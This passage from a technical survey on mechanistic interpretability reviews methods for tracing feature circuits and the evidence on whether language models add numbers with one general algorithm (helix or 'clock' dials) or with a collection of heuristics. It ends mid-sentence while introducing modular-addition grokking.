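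In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace the causes of attention instead of freezing it. When a head attends from one word to another, they split what earlier parts of the model wrote into the stream into contributions, each along one of the directions the head responds to. They then remove the most important contributions one by one until the head no longer attends to that word. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. The method still produces one circuit per prompt, so it explains the attention on each prompt without showing whether the same rule sets it on others.

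### Weights that hold for every input

Researchers saw early on that explanations of single inputs would be hard to generalise. In 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gave the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching on one input can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs shows the general pattern but loses what happened on each one.

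The 2024 work offered a way to have both. Along the direct path through the residual stream, the contribution of one transcoder feature to another is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder · the later feature's encoder),

where the encoder is the direction that the later feature reads from the stream. Only the activation depends on the input. The second factor is a virtual weight, which researchers can calculate from the transcoders without running the model. For a CLT, it uses the sum of the decoders for all the layers between the two features.

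A similar calculation connects features directly to the model's vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest weights included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these tokens, the researchers could tell that the feature responds to European surnames, mainly Polish ones, without reading any text that activated it.

But a virtual weight alone doesn't determine what happens on a given input. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that, with TopK transcoders, the formula depends on which features are selected for the input being studied. Contributions that travel through attention heads also depend on the prompt.

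A bigger difficulty is interference. All features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight between them. In a stream of a thousand dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.03. But out of ten million random directions, several hundred would reach 0.13 or more with any given one. A large weight between two features has no effect if they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

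They therefore weighted each connection by how often and how strongly the features are active together. For a source feature *i* and a target feature *j*, with activations *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ and virtual weight *V*ᵢⱼ, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = *V*ᵢⱼ × average of (*a*ᵢ if *a*ⱼ > 0, otherwise 0),

with the average taken over a large collection of text. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so the team preferred a target-weighted version, TWERA:

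TWERA = *V*ᵢⱼ × average(*a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ) / average(*a*ⱼ).

With this weighting, many more of the strongest connections of the game-name feature made sense.

TWERA does more than remove interference, though. Here are four made-up sources for one target, which always has the same strength when it is active:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source's average activation while the target is active | TWERA |
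|---|---|---|---|
| Never occurs with the target | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the target switched off | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Active at strength 10 in one case out of 20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Always active at strength 10 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |

The weighting removes the useless connection in the first row, as intended. It also removes the connection in the second row, although the feature there may be why the target is inactive on thousands of inputs. It ranks the last connection above the third, although the last one's virtual weight is only a tenth as large. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they found many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA values.

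The ranking therefore depends partly on the text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes this criticism, noting that TWERA can differ greatly from the transcoder's own weights. If 6 and 9 appear together far more often than 7 and 8, the features for 6 + 9 will seem more important to an answer ending in 5, even if the network treats both pairs the same way.

Other ways to deal with interference include looking only at features that are active in a narrow domain, which worked well for addition, and learning which weights matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested the second approach on a toy model with a 128-by-128 table of virtual weights, ranking the weights and setting all but the top ones to zero. With the best ranking, the reduced model made smaller errors than the full one, so some of the interference was harming the toy model. In a language model, where nobody knows which weights are interference,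 a better score wouldn't prove that the removed weights were irrelevant to how the model works.

A third approach trains the connections to be sparse from the start. In an early-stage project on the six-layer model Pythia-70M, a researcher trained CLTs and SAEs together so that each feature could depend on only a limited set of earlier ones. Two features are connected either on every input or on none, and the method can keep inhibitory connections. The attention patterns still came from the original model. Many features and connections seemed interpretable, but reconstruction was poor and many features never became active.

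Feature splitting was also a problem. A later feature might need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others when one connection from "animal" would be enough. Virtual weights can't fix this, because they only describe how features connect after the tool has split them. Similarly, correct weights for all nine cases of *b* would still describe them as separate cases.

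### Comparing graphs across prompts

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, though one might expect the same features to appear in every graph if one mechanism handles many prompts. Features also seemed to become less general as the CLT got larger, so at least some of the variety depends on the tool. The team usually groups related features by hand, which makes it hard to study how far a mechanism generalises, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts.

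Newer methods form the groups automatically by comparing prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, show why one prompt is not enough. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in Gemma-2-2B is most active on "is", so it appears to detect that word. On other prompts, it is active on whichever word comes just before "capital" ("is", "the" or "as"), so its role is to promote the word "capital".

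For this prompt, their method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. They then tested the groups for 50 states by suppressing one state's features and boosting another's. The answer changed to the second state's capital for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of random features from the same layers. For similar questions about painters, the swap succeeded only 18.9% of the time.

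The groups clearly affect the answer, but this isn't evidence of one reusable step from state to capital. For each pair, the researchers counted the best result from seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and some of these combinations boost the new capital's features directly.

Arora and colleagues group neurons that depend on the same input words and contribute to the same outputs, averaging this similarity over the prompts where both neurons appear in the circuit. If two neurons never appear in the same circuit, their similarity is zero. This seriously limits the method's ability to find an algorithm that has been split into pieces, because the pieces may handle different inputs and never appear in the same circuit. The grouping step can still join two pieces indirectly, but only if other neurons overlap with both.

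The choice of average also matters. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools graphs for a single fact over several phrasings and calculates two scores for each feature. Suppose one feature has a value of 1 on all four phrasings, and another has a value of 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. The score that rewards breadth gives the first feature 1 and the second 0.25, while the score that rewards peaks gives them 1 and 2. The method also discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. That is reasonable while the fact stays the same, but across different facts it could discard part of a general mechanism. For example, when a model multiplies *a* by *b*, raising *a* raises the answer if *b* is positive and lowers it if *b* is negative.

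### What a shared core shows

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) reports that graphs for different prompts share a core set of features but otherwise vary. Its graphs explain a linear probe's score instead of the next token. Palit and colleagues trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and compared graphs from 100 prompts for each concept in Gemma-2-2B. The features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues call these features a "stable mechanistic core".

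The core is less uniform than that suggests. The two main toxicity features each appeared in about half of the prompts, and three of the truthfulness features each appeared in only 14 to 21 out of 100. Some of the excess over random features probably comes from how the team chose the core features. A feature that appears in only one or two prompts can hardly help predict scores across 100, so the best predictors tend to be common.

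The most widely shared features also seem to reflect what the prompts have in common. One sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts but was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it apparently detects the style of film reviews. A reasoning feature appeared in 71 prompts and in none of the graphs for simple recall. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which were common in the reasoning questions.

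Separate heuristics would overlap in this way if they used the same inputs. In the digit task, the graphs for 6 + 9 and 6 + 8 would both contain a detector for 6, whether the network used a table, a bag of heuristics or a dial. Overlap would be better evidence of a general algorithm if the shared features lay between the inputs and the answer and did the same job on every prompt. The ablations by Palit and colleagues removed sets of features chosen separately for each prompt, so they didn't test for such features.

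A lack of overlap between circuits isn't conclusive either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for dissimilar circuits that identify which person in a sentence receives something. They found two that were always right but shared only 4.1% of their connections.

A more direct test is to take the parts that seem specific to one kind of input and see whether they help with another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to produce D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using an automated method that removes connections that barely affect the output.

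Most of the circuits' apparent specialisation came from the extraction method, and the authors call it "phantom specialization". In the largest model, only 15.4% of the connections appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. But connections that appeared for only one condition improved accuracy on the others 81% to 97% as much as on that one. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even two circuits extracted from the same band in the largest model shared only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands.

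They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised list of word pairs after another. In six models that used different parts for the two rules, the tests found differences in both structure and function.

This is good evidence that different circuits can be samples of one mechanism. However, these circuits are made up of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the study did not test individual features. Two inputs could use the same MLP layer and still depend on separate heuristics inside it.

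Franco and colleagues looked at a finer level and found differences that may be real. On the same task of identifying who receives something, their circuits clustered by the form of the prompt. In GPT-2, the order of the names mattered most, and heads received different signals in each cluster. Across languages, the circuits often used the same heads, but the signals were often specific to one language, which a comparison of heads alone would have missed. However, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, nobody checked whether the mechanism from one cluster would also work in another, so the different signals could still be parts of one general rule.

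## Is addition in language models one algorithm or many rules?

Addition is the best-studied behaviour of real language models that researchers have described both as one algorithm and as many rules. Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons and concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics. Others have traced addition through CLT features, fitted formulas to the models' representations of numbers, and moved sums from one prompt to another. These researchers mostly agree on what the parts they find respond to, but not on whether those parts belong to a single procedure.

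### Three pathways for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and built an attribution graph for its answer, 95. To see what each feature in the graph does, they recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted the results on a grid with one number along each axis. Features that respond to only one of the numbers appear as stripes, those that respond to the sum appear as diagonal lines, and those that respond to both last digits appear as regular patterns of dots.

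They found three main kinds of feature:

- **Operand features** respond to one number, either exactly (59), by its last digit (any number ending in 9) or approximately (somewhere near 57).
- **Lookup-table features** respond to a combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, or something near 36 plus something near 60.
- **Sum features** respond to a property of the result, such as ending in 5 or being near 92.

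These features form pathways of different precision. An approximate pathway gives a sum near 92, a last-digit pathway gives a 5, and a third has intermediate precision. Together they favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original activations. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 this way weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway but left the approximate sum mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, so they warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the approximate features weakened the approximate pathway and left the last digit unchanged.

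So the model handles the approximate size and the last digit separately. We would expect this from heuristics, but also from a single scheme that stores each number as a coarse reading and a fine one, as a clock does with its hour and minute hands.

The pattern seen in 36 + 59 also appears in other sums. The team examined the virtual weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and could interpret most of the connections. Operand features again fed lookup-table features, which fed sum features. Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers.

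Ameisen and colleagues interpret these features as heuristics. But they think some of the less important ones, which respond roughly periodically and are hard to interpret, may be artifacts of periodic structure in how the model represents numbers.

### Why a table appears

The lookup-table features partly reflect a limit on what one feature can do. A CLT feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Let *p*₁ be what a first digit of 1 contributes to the total and *q*₄ what a second digit of 4 contributes, and so on. Then

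(*p*₁ + *q*₄) + (*p*₂ + *q*₃) = (*p*₁ + *q*₃) + (*p*₂ + *q*₄).

A feature that reads two digits separately adds a contribution from each and is active when the total is above a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature is also active on a pair that doesn't add up to 5. No such feature can respond to exactly the pairs whose sum is 5 unless an intermediate step comes first.

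Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the architecture of both the model and the CLT. But the limit doesn't determine what the intermediate step looks like. A model could combine the outputs of a few neurons with broad, overlapping responses, and the CLT's sparsity penalty would still favour narrow features, each for one pair of digits. The table could therefore come from either the model or the CLT.

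### The same feature outside arithmetic

The lookup-table feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. Anthropic's researchers found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one observation started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. It was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. The model can get the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 features with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

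The model can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. In the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9, but they also feed into the features that lead to 27 when the prompt contains a multiplication.

This feature works in very different kinds of text, so the model doesn't learn separate addition facts for each kind. But the feature covers only one pair of last digits, and we can't tell from this reuse whether the hundred possible pairs have a hundred separate entries or share one mechanism.

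### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts from how models represent numbers instead of from features. It studies how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, and analyses GPT-J in most detail because its neurons have a simpler design than Llama's.

They first ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the activations after the first layer. The strongest short patterns repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, there was also a direction along which the activations increased almost in a straight line. They combined these patterns in a formula for the activations *h* that represent a number *a*:

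*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the number's size and two for each period *T*, and the matrix *C* places them in the model's activation space. With only one period, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, which circles while moving steadily forward. With four periods, each number has a position on four dials. The ten-position dial from earlier sections is the one with period 10.

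To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activations with those the formula predicts for *a*. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer to *a* + *b* by 7.21. Copying in the real activations for *a* raised it by 8.34, nine directions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with a similar number of terms raised it by 3.09. The formula also worked for numbers left out of the fit, and it had no effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting.

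### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning these dials. The idea, called the Clock algorithm, comes from work on small networks trained on modular arithmetic. In GPT-J, it has four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
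3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

There is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix. At some layers, the nine-part formula for *a* + *b* restored the answer better than 27 directions chosen to capture the variation in the activations. When Kantamneni and Tegmark set all but about 4,600 neurons (1% of the total) to their average activity, the model still got 80% of the tested sums right. The inputs to these 4,600 neurons rose and fell periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When the inputs were replaced with fitted waves of the same four periods, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

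The evidence is weakest for the third step, which is the one that distinguishes an algorithm from a table. Turning a dial requires multiplication, as in the rotation formula in the previous section. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication in the network. They showed that the inputs are helices and the output is a helix, which would also be true of a table that stores the resulting position for each pair of input positions. Ameisen and colleagues note that their CLT features look like coarse and fine versions of the Clock method, so the two accounts differ mainly on the third step, which neither can fully describe.

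Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% are too high by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step, where the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers exactly 10 away from the right answer also score well. Forgotten carries are probably not the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. The errors fit an imprecise general procedure, but a reliable last-digit heuristic combined with a poor estimate of size would produce the same ones.

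### Six months after August

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from questions that don't look like addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. For questions that span at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of those about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

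Joshua Engels and others had already found that language models represent months and weekdays in circles, so a model could answer by moving six places around a circle of twelve months, without using numbers. But the model doesn't treat the step from December to January like any other step, as it would if it used this method. On questions that span up to two cycles, it was always right when the month's number plus the offset was no more than 12, and right only 55% of the time when the total was higher.

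To find out where and how the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS is a form of activation patching that copies only a small set of directions, chosen to carry one particular variable, such as the starting month, even if no single neuron does. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down a hypothesis as a simple program with named variables, here the starting month, the offset and the resulting month.
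2. The researcher pairs an original prompt, such as "two months after April", with another, such as "six months after October". If only the starting month moves from the second prompt to the first, the program predicts "December", two months after October.
3. DAS copies only part of the activity from the second prompt. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations on the two prompts, the new activation is *h*₁ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*₂ − *R*ᵀ*h*₁). The columns of *R* are a few perpendicular directions of length 1. Everything outside those directions stays as it was on the first prompt.
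4. Training adjusts *R*, but not the model, until the model's answers match the program's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures how often they match on pairs that were not part of the training.

For months, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting month gave the predicted answer 93% of the time, and copying the offset did so 97.5% of the time. Just after that MLP, copying the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while copying the result now worked 85% of the time. The same change happened there for weekdays and hours, so this MLP seems to combine much of the information about the start and offset. In ordinary addition, the two numbers were already harder to separate before layer 18, where copying one of them worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

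Unlike ordinary patching, DAS searches for directions that make the model behave as a hypothesis predicts, so it might find some that change the answer in a way the model never does by itself. Testing on new pairs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The team's next experiments are more convincing because they involved moving activity between tasks, which DAS had not been trained to do.

### Moving a sum between tasks

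If the model answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, it should represent 14 internally. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activity from month questions into ordinary additions, using only the directions that DAS had found for the results of the two tasks. If the model does represent 14, copying from the August question should make it answer 14, whatever addition is in the prompt.

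This worked in more than 60% of cases at layer 18, if we count answers that were too high by exactly 100 as successes. The model never answered with the name of a month. Two questions whose answer is March, one with a total of 3 and one with a total of 15, produced different numbers. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so the model can't be representing the total on that circle alone.

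Copying activity in the other direction also worked. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with "February". This worked about as often for months as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention, and at least 40% of the time for all three kinds of question.

The first experiment also helped explain the model's mistakes. For month questions the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activity still produced the correct total (here, 30) 63% of the time. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to the right month (June, in this example). The study didn't investigate how the conversion works.

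The circle of months does exist in the model. Probes found circular structure at the input word's position throughout the layers, but they didn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was done. The probes searched only the five directions with the most variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle, but the difference between 3 and 15 is evidence that doesn't depend on the probes. A feature manifold can therefore exist in a model without being used in a computation it seems well suited to.

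### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that do the adding. For each neuron, they measured how much of its output direction lies within the directions DAS had found for the result. In ordinary addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 16 also passed the threshold for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. Only one neuron passed it for hours but not for addition. The team chose the threshold by eye, so the count of 28 is somewhat arbitrary.

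The team tested these 28 neurons with two ablations. In one, they set them to zero. In the other, they set all the layer's other neurons to zero.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets from 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, offsets from 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
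| Hours, offsets from 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The first ablation is slightly circular, because the team chose these neurons for writing to directions that determine the answer. The second ablation, which removed the other 99.8% of the layer's neurons, avoids this problem. It lowered addition accuracy by only nine percentage points, so this layer doesn't contain hundreds of other rules that the answer depends on. But the other layers were intact in both experiments, and without the 28 neurons the model still got almost a quarter of additions right, far more than chance, so something other than these neurons can do some of the addition.

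These results seem to conflict with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that reproducing the arithmetic of a closely related Llama model requires about 200 neurons per layer across 16 layers. The two studies may describe different stages of the computation. If Llama works like GPT-J, many of the neurons in later layers convert a finished sum into scores for possible answers. A neuron that promotes answers near 250 would then use a result that earlier neurons had already computed.

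### Dials of different sizes

The 28 neurons fall into six groups. Each group's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its neurons write to a circle in activation space with the same period. The groups write in perpendicular directions, so they don't interfere with one another. All six periods divide 100, and the model uses these base-10 periods even to add hours, though none of them matches the 12 months, 7 weekdays or 24 hours.

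For the question "It is currently 18:00. What time will it be in four hours?", the model has to add 18 and 4. The team plotted what each neuron adds to its circle as an arrow, and found that the arrows in each group add up to one that points towards the position of 22:

| Period | Position of 22 | Angle | Distance to 21 or 23 | Numbers below 100 still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | 180° | all even numbers |
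| 5 | 2 | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, 42, …, 92 |
| 10 | 2 | 72° | 36° | the same ten numbers |
| 20 | 2 | 36° | 18° | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |

The last column applies each dial in turn, so the second row contains the even numbers that have a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A dial with period 50 would narrow these to just 22.

A single dial with period 100 could also tell these numbers apart, but 22 is only 3.6 degrees from 21 and 23 on that dial, so a small error would give a wrong answer. On the dial with period 2, the neighbours are on the opposite side. Using both kinds of dial makes it easier to separate neighbouring numbers with the small ones and distant numbers with the large ones. Small errors matter in GPT-J too. Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated that it would get less than 20% of sums below 100 right if it added using only its straight-line representation of size, even though a straight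 line fits that representation almost perfectly. Its actual accuracy is over 80%.

The dials may also explain the answers that were exactly 100 too high. Because every period divides 100, 14 and 114 have the same position on all six dials. To tell them apart, the model needs other information, such as the size of the sum. Feucht and colleagues point out that the totals in month questions are always small, so the model may never represent the hundreds when it answers them.

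### Where the multiplication might be

Llama's neurons can do something that GPT-J's can't do in one step. Each has two sets of input weights, a gate *g* and a second set *u*, and its activation is

SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron multiplies two readings of the same activations. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons split the work, with one set of weights reading mainly the starting hour and the other reading mainly the offset. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this lets the model combine the two through multiplication, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J.

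Multiplication also removes the limit that forced the CLT to use an intermediate step. Suppose a neuron's gate is positive when the first digit is 1 and negative when it is 2, and its other reading is positive when the second digit is 4 and negative when it is 3. The product is then positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but negative for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. No CLT feature that reads the two digits separately can match this pattern, so a CLT trained on a model like Llama would need several features or layers to do what one neuron does in one step.

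The six neurons with period 5 add remainders jointly, although a single one can still look like an entry in a table. In one of them, the gate responds to hours that are multiples of five, and the other reading responds to offsets that leave 1 after division by 5. That neuron could be described as storing the fact that a remainder of 0 plus a remainder of 1 gives a remainder of 1. But a table with one neuron per fact would need 25 neurons, one for each pair of remainders. The six neurons' combined output points roughly to the right remainder for all 25 pairs, and for a fixed offset it turns around the circle as the starting hour changes.

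The evidence is less clear for ordinary addition, where both sets of weights in all 28 neurons read both numbers. The model has already partly combined the two numbers before layer 18, so some of the computation apparently happens earlier, in a form that nobody has described.

### One neuron with two descriptions

Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2. According to Feucht and colleagues, one is active when one number is even and the other is odd, and the second is active only when both numbers are even. When the team removed just these two neurons, the model's predictions shifted from the right answer towards neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

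The second neuron almost exactly matches the example heuristic from the start, a rule that favours even answers when both numbers are even. Removing this neuron and its partner damages what the rule predicts. It would be reasonable for Nikankin and colleagues' program to label the neuron a remainder heuristic.

It is also part of the dial with period 2. On this dial, an even number is at +1 and an odd number at −1, and the position of the sum is

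cos(π(*a* + *b*)) = cos(π*a*) × cos(π*b*).

This single multiplication covers all four combinations of even and odd. The two neurons write in opposite directions along almost the same line, as they would if one raised a single quantity and the other lowered it. On this reading, "even plus even" is one case of a formula with the same form as those for the other five dials.

Both descriptions of the neuron are true, and studying this one neuron more closely could not show which is better. The evidence has to come from the rest of the group. The neurons form six perpendicular sets, each with its own period and each writing to a circle of the same period. We would expect this from one code for numbers, but it would be a surprising coincidence if every neuron were a separate rule. The neurons don't fit the single-code description perfectly, though. If the second neuron really is active only when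 both numbers are even, the model must get the parity of two odd numbers in some other way, whereas a textbook version of the formula would treat the two cases alike.

By the definition used here, the step in layer 18, with its dials working side by side, is closer to a general algorithm that runs on several scales at once than to a bag of heuristics. Every input passes through the same neurons and the same kind of multiplication, and no dial is reserved for particular sums. The step does resemble a bag of heuristics in that each dial narrows down the answer independently and the results add up.

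### Symbols, words and code

If a model had learned addition as many separate rules, it might use different ones for "6+9=", for a word problem and for a line of Python. Naganna and colleagues tested this on three Llama models in July 2026. For each format, they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. In Llama-3-8B, the three lists overlapped most when they included only the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

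They then looked for problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer fixed more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons fixed almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

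The test supports a shared circuit but is weaker evidence of how that circuit adds. The successful run used the same two numbers, and its later layers already contained the right answer, so copying their activity may simply supply that answer. The result shows that neurons use the same code for the answer in both formats, but a lookup table or a set of heuristics could also use a common code.

Nikankin and colleagues' labels were less stable across formats than the neurons were. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition received exactly the same kinds of label in all three formats, compared with 20% to 25% for the other three operators. The labels usually overlapped in part, and far more than they would by chance. But if a neuron helps to solve the same problem in different formats and its label changes, the label probably captures only part of what the neuron does.

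### Carries and digits

Column addition, the method taught in school, is another general algorithm a model could use. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find out at which layers different kinds of information become available. Information about the form of the problem came first. By layer 14, probes could distinguish *a* + *b*, *b* + *a* and *a* + *a* almost perfectly. By layer 19, they could tell almost perfectly whether the sum involved a carry in any of its three digits. The individual digits of the result became clear later, and the right answer first ranked top between layers 23 and 31. Yan takes this sequence as evidence that the model computes sums and doesn't just recall them.

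A carry can be read from the activations even if the model didn't use it to compute the sum. Someone who knows that a sum ends in 5 and that one of the numbers ends in 9 can infer that there was a carry, however the sum was computed. In column addition, the carries and digits are computed first and then combined into the result. Here, the probes for the sum reached almost 100% at the same layer as the probes for carries, and before the probes for the digits. This order is only weak evidence against column addition, because the probes for the sum only had to distinguish ten consecutive numbers, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit.

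Yan's study used no intervention to test whether the model uses any of this information. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the 1, but the attribution graph for that sum contains no step like the carrying taught in school. Dials make an explicit carry unnecessary, because the dial with period 100 turns past a multiple of ten just as it turns past any other number.

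### What still doesn't fit

Some features that Ameisen and colleagues consider important can't be described simply in terms of dials. They respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95. The numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999) don't recur at any regular interval. Another feature promotes "simple" numbers, including small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. These look like real heuristics about how people write numbers. They might help the model choose an answer after it has computed a sum, but nobody has ruled out that they help compute the sum itself.

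Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by turning its dials to a chosen number, with mixed results. They had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, and even then the method worked well on average but failed almost completely on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Other parts of the model evidently also influence the result. The findings for weekdays were inconsistent. Sums copied from weekday questions came out too high by 4, as if Monday were day 5, while the steering experiments worked best with Saturday as day 0, which would make Monday day 2. Feucht and colleagues call this "messy" and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

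Addition is less accurate on large numbers in every account. When Feucht and colleagues kept only their 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the additional mistakes came from sums in which both numbers were large. They probably missed some neurons with long periods. Even when intact, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama all make more mistakes on larger numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this in GPT-J to a slight general bias toward smaller answers, which would also explain why its answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

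The models also differ. The helix for the sum restored the answer less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's multiplying neurons let it use other methods. Their formula also left out the periods of 20 and 50 that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama, which may explain part of the gap. Models that split numbers into separate digits, such as Gemma 2, need a further procedure to combine them. Nobody has tested whether the lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are pieces of dials.

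The case for one mechanism is also weaker for operations other than addition. The helix formula worked well for subtracting 23, but for dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, nine directions chosen only to capture variation did better. Naganna and colleagues could repair 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, compared with more than 97% of failed additions. A model that adds by turning dials may still need something closer to a bag of heuristics to multiply, because multiplying two numbers doesn't correspond to a simple turn of a dial.

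## What do small networks with known solutions show?

Accounts of how language models add are weakest on the step that combines the two numbers. Researchers can examine that step much more closely in small networks trained on a single arithmetic task, which they can run on every possible input.

The usual task is modular addition, finding the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by a fixed number *p*. With *p* = 10, the remainder is the last digit of the sum. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used *p* = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Memorised answers can't explain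 success on unseen pairs, though a set of heuristics might.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues' explanation is the original Clock algorithm, which others later looked for in language models. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The network then adds the angles, using

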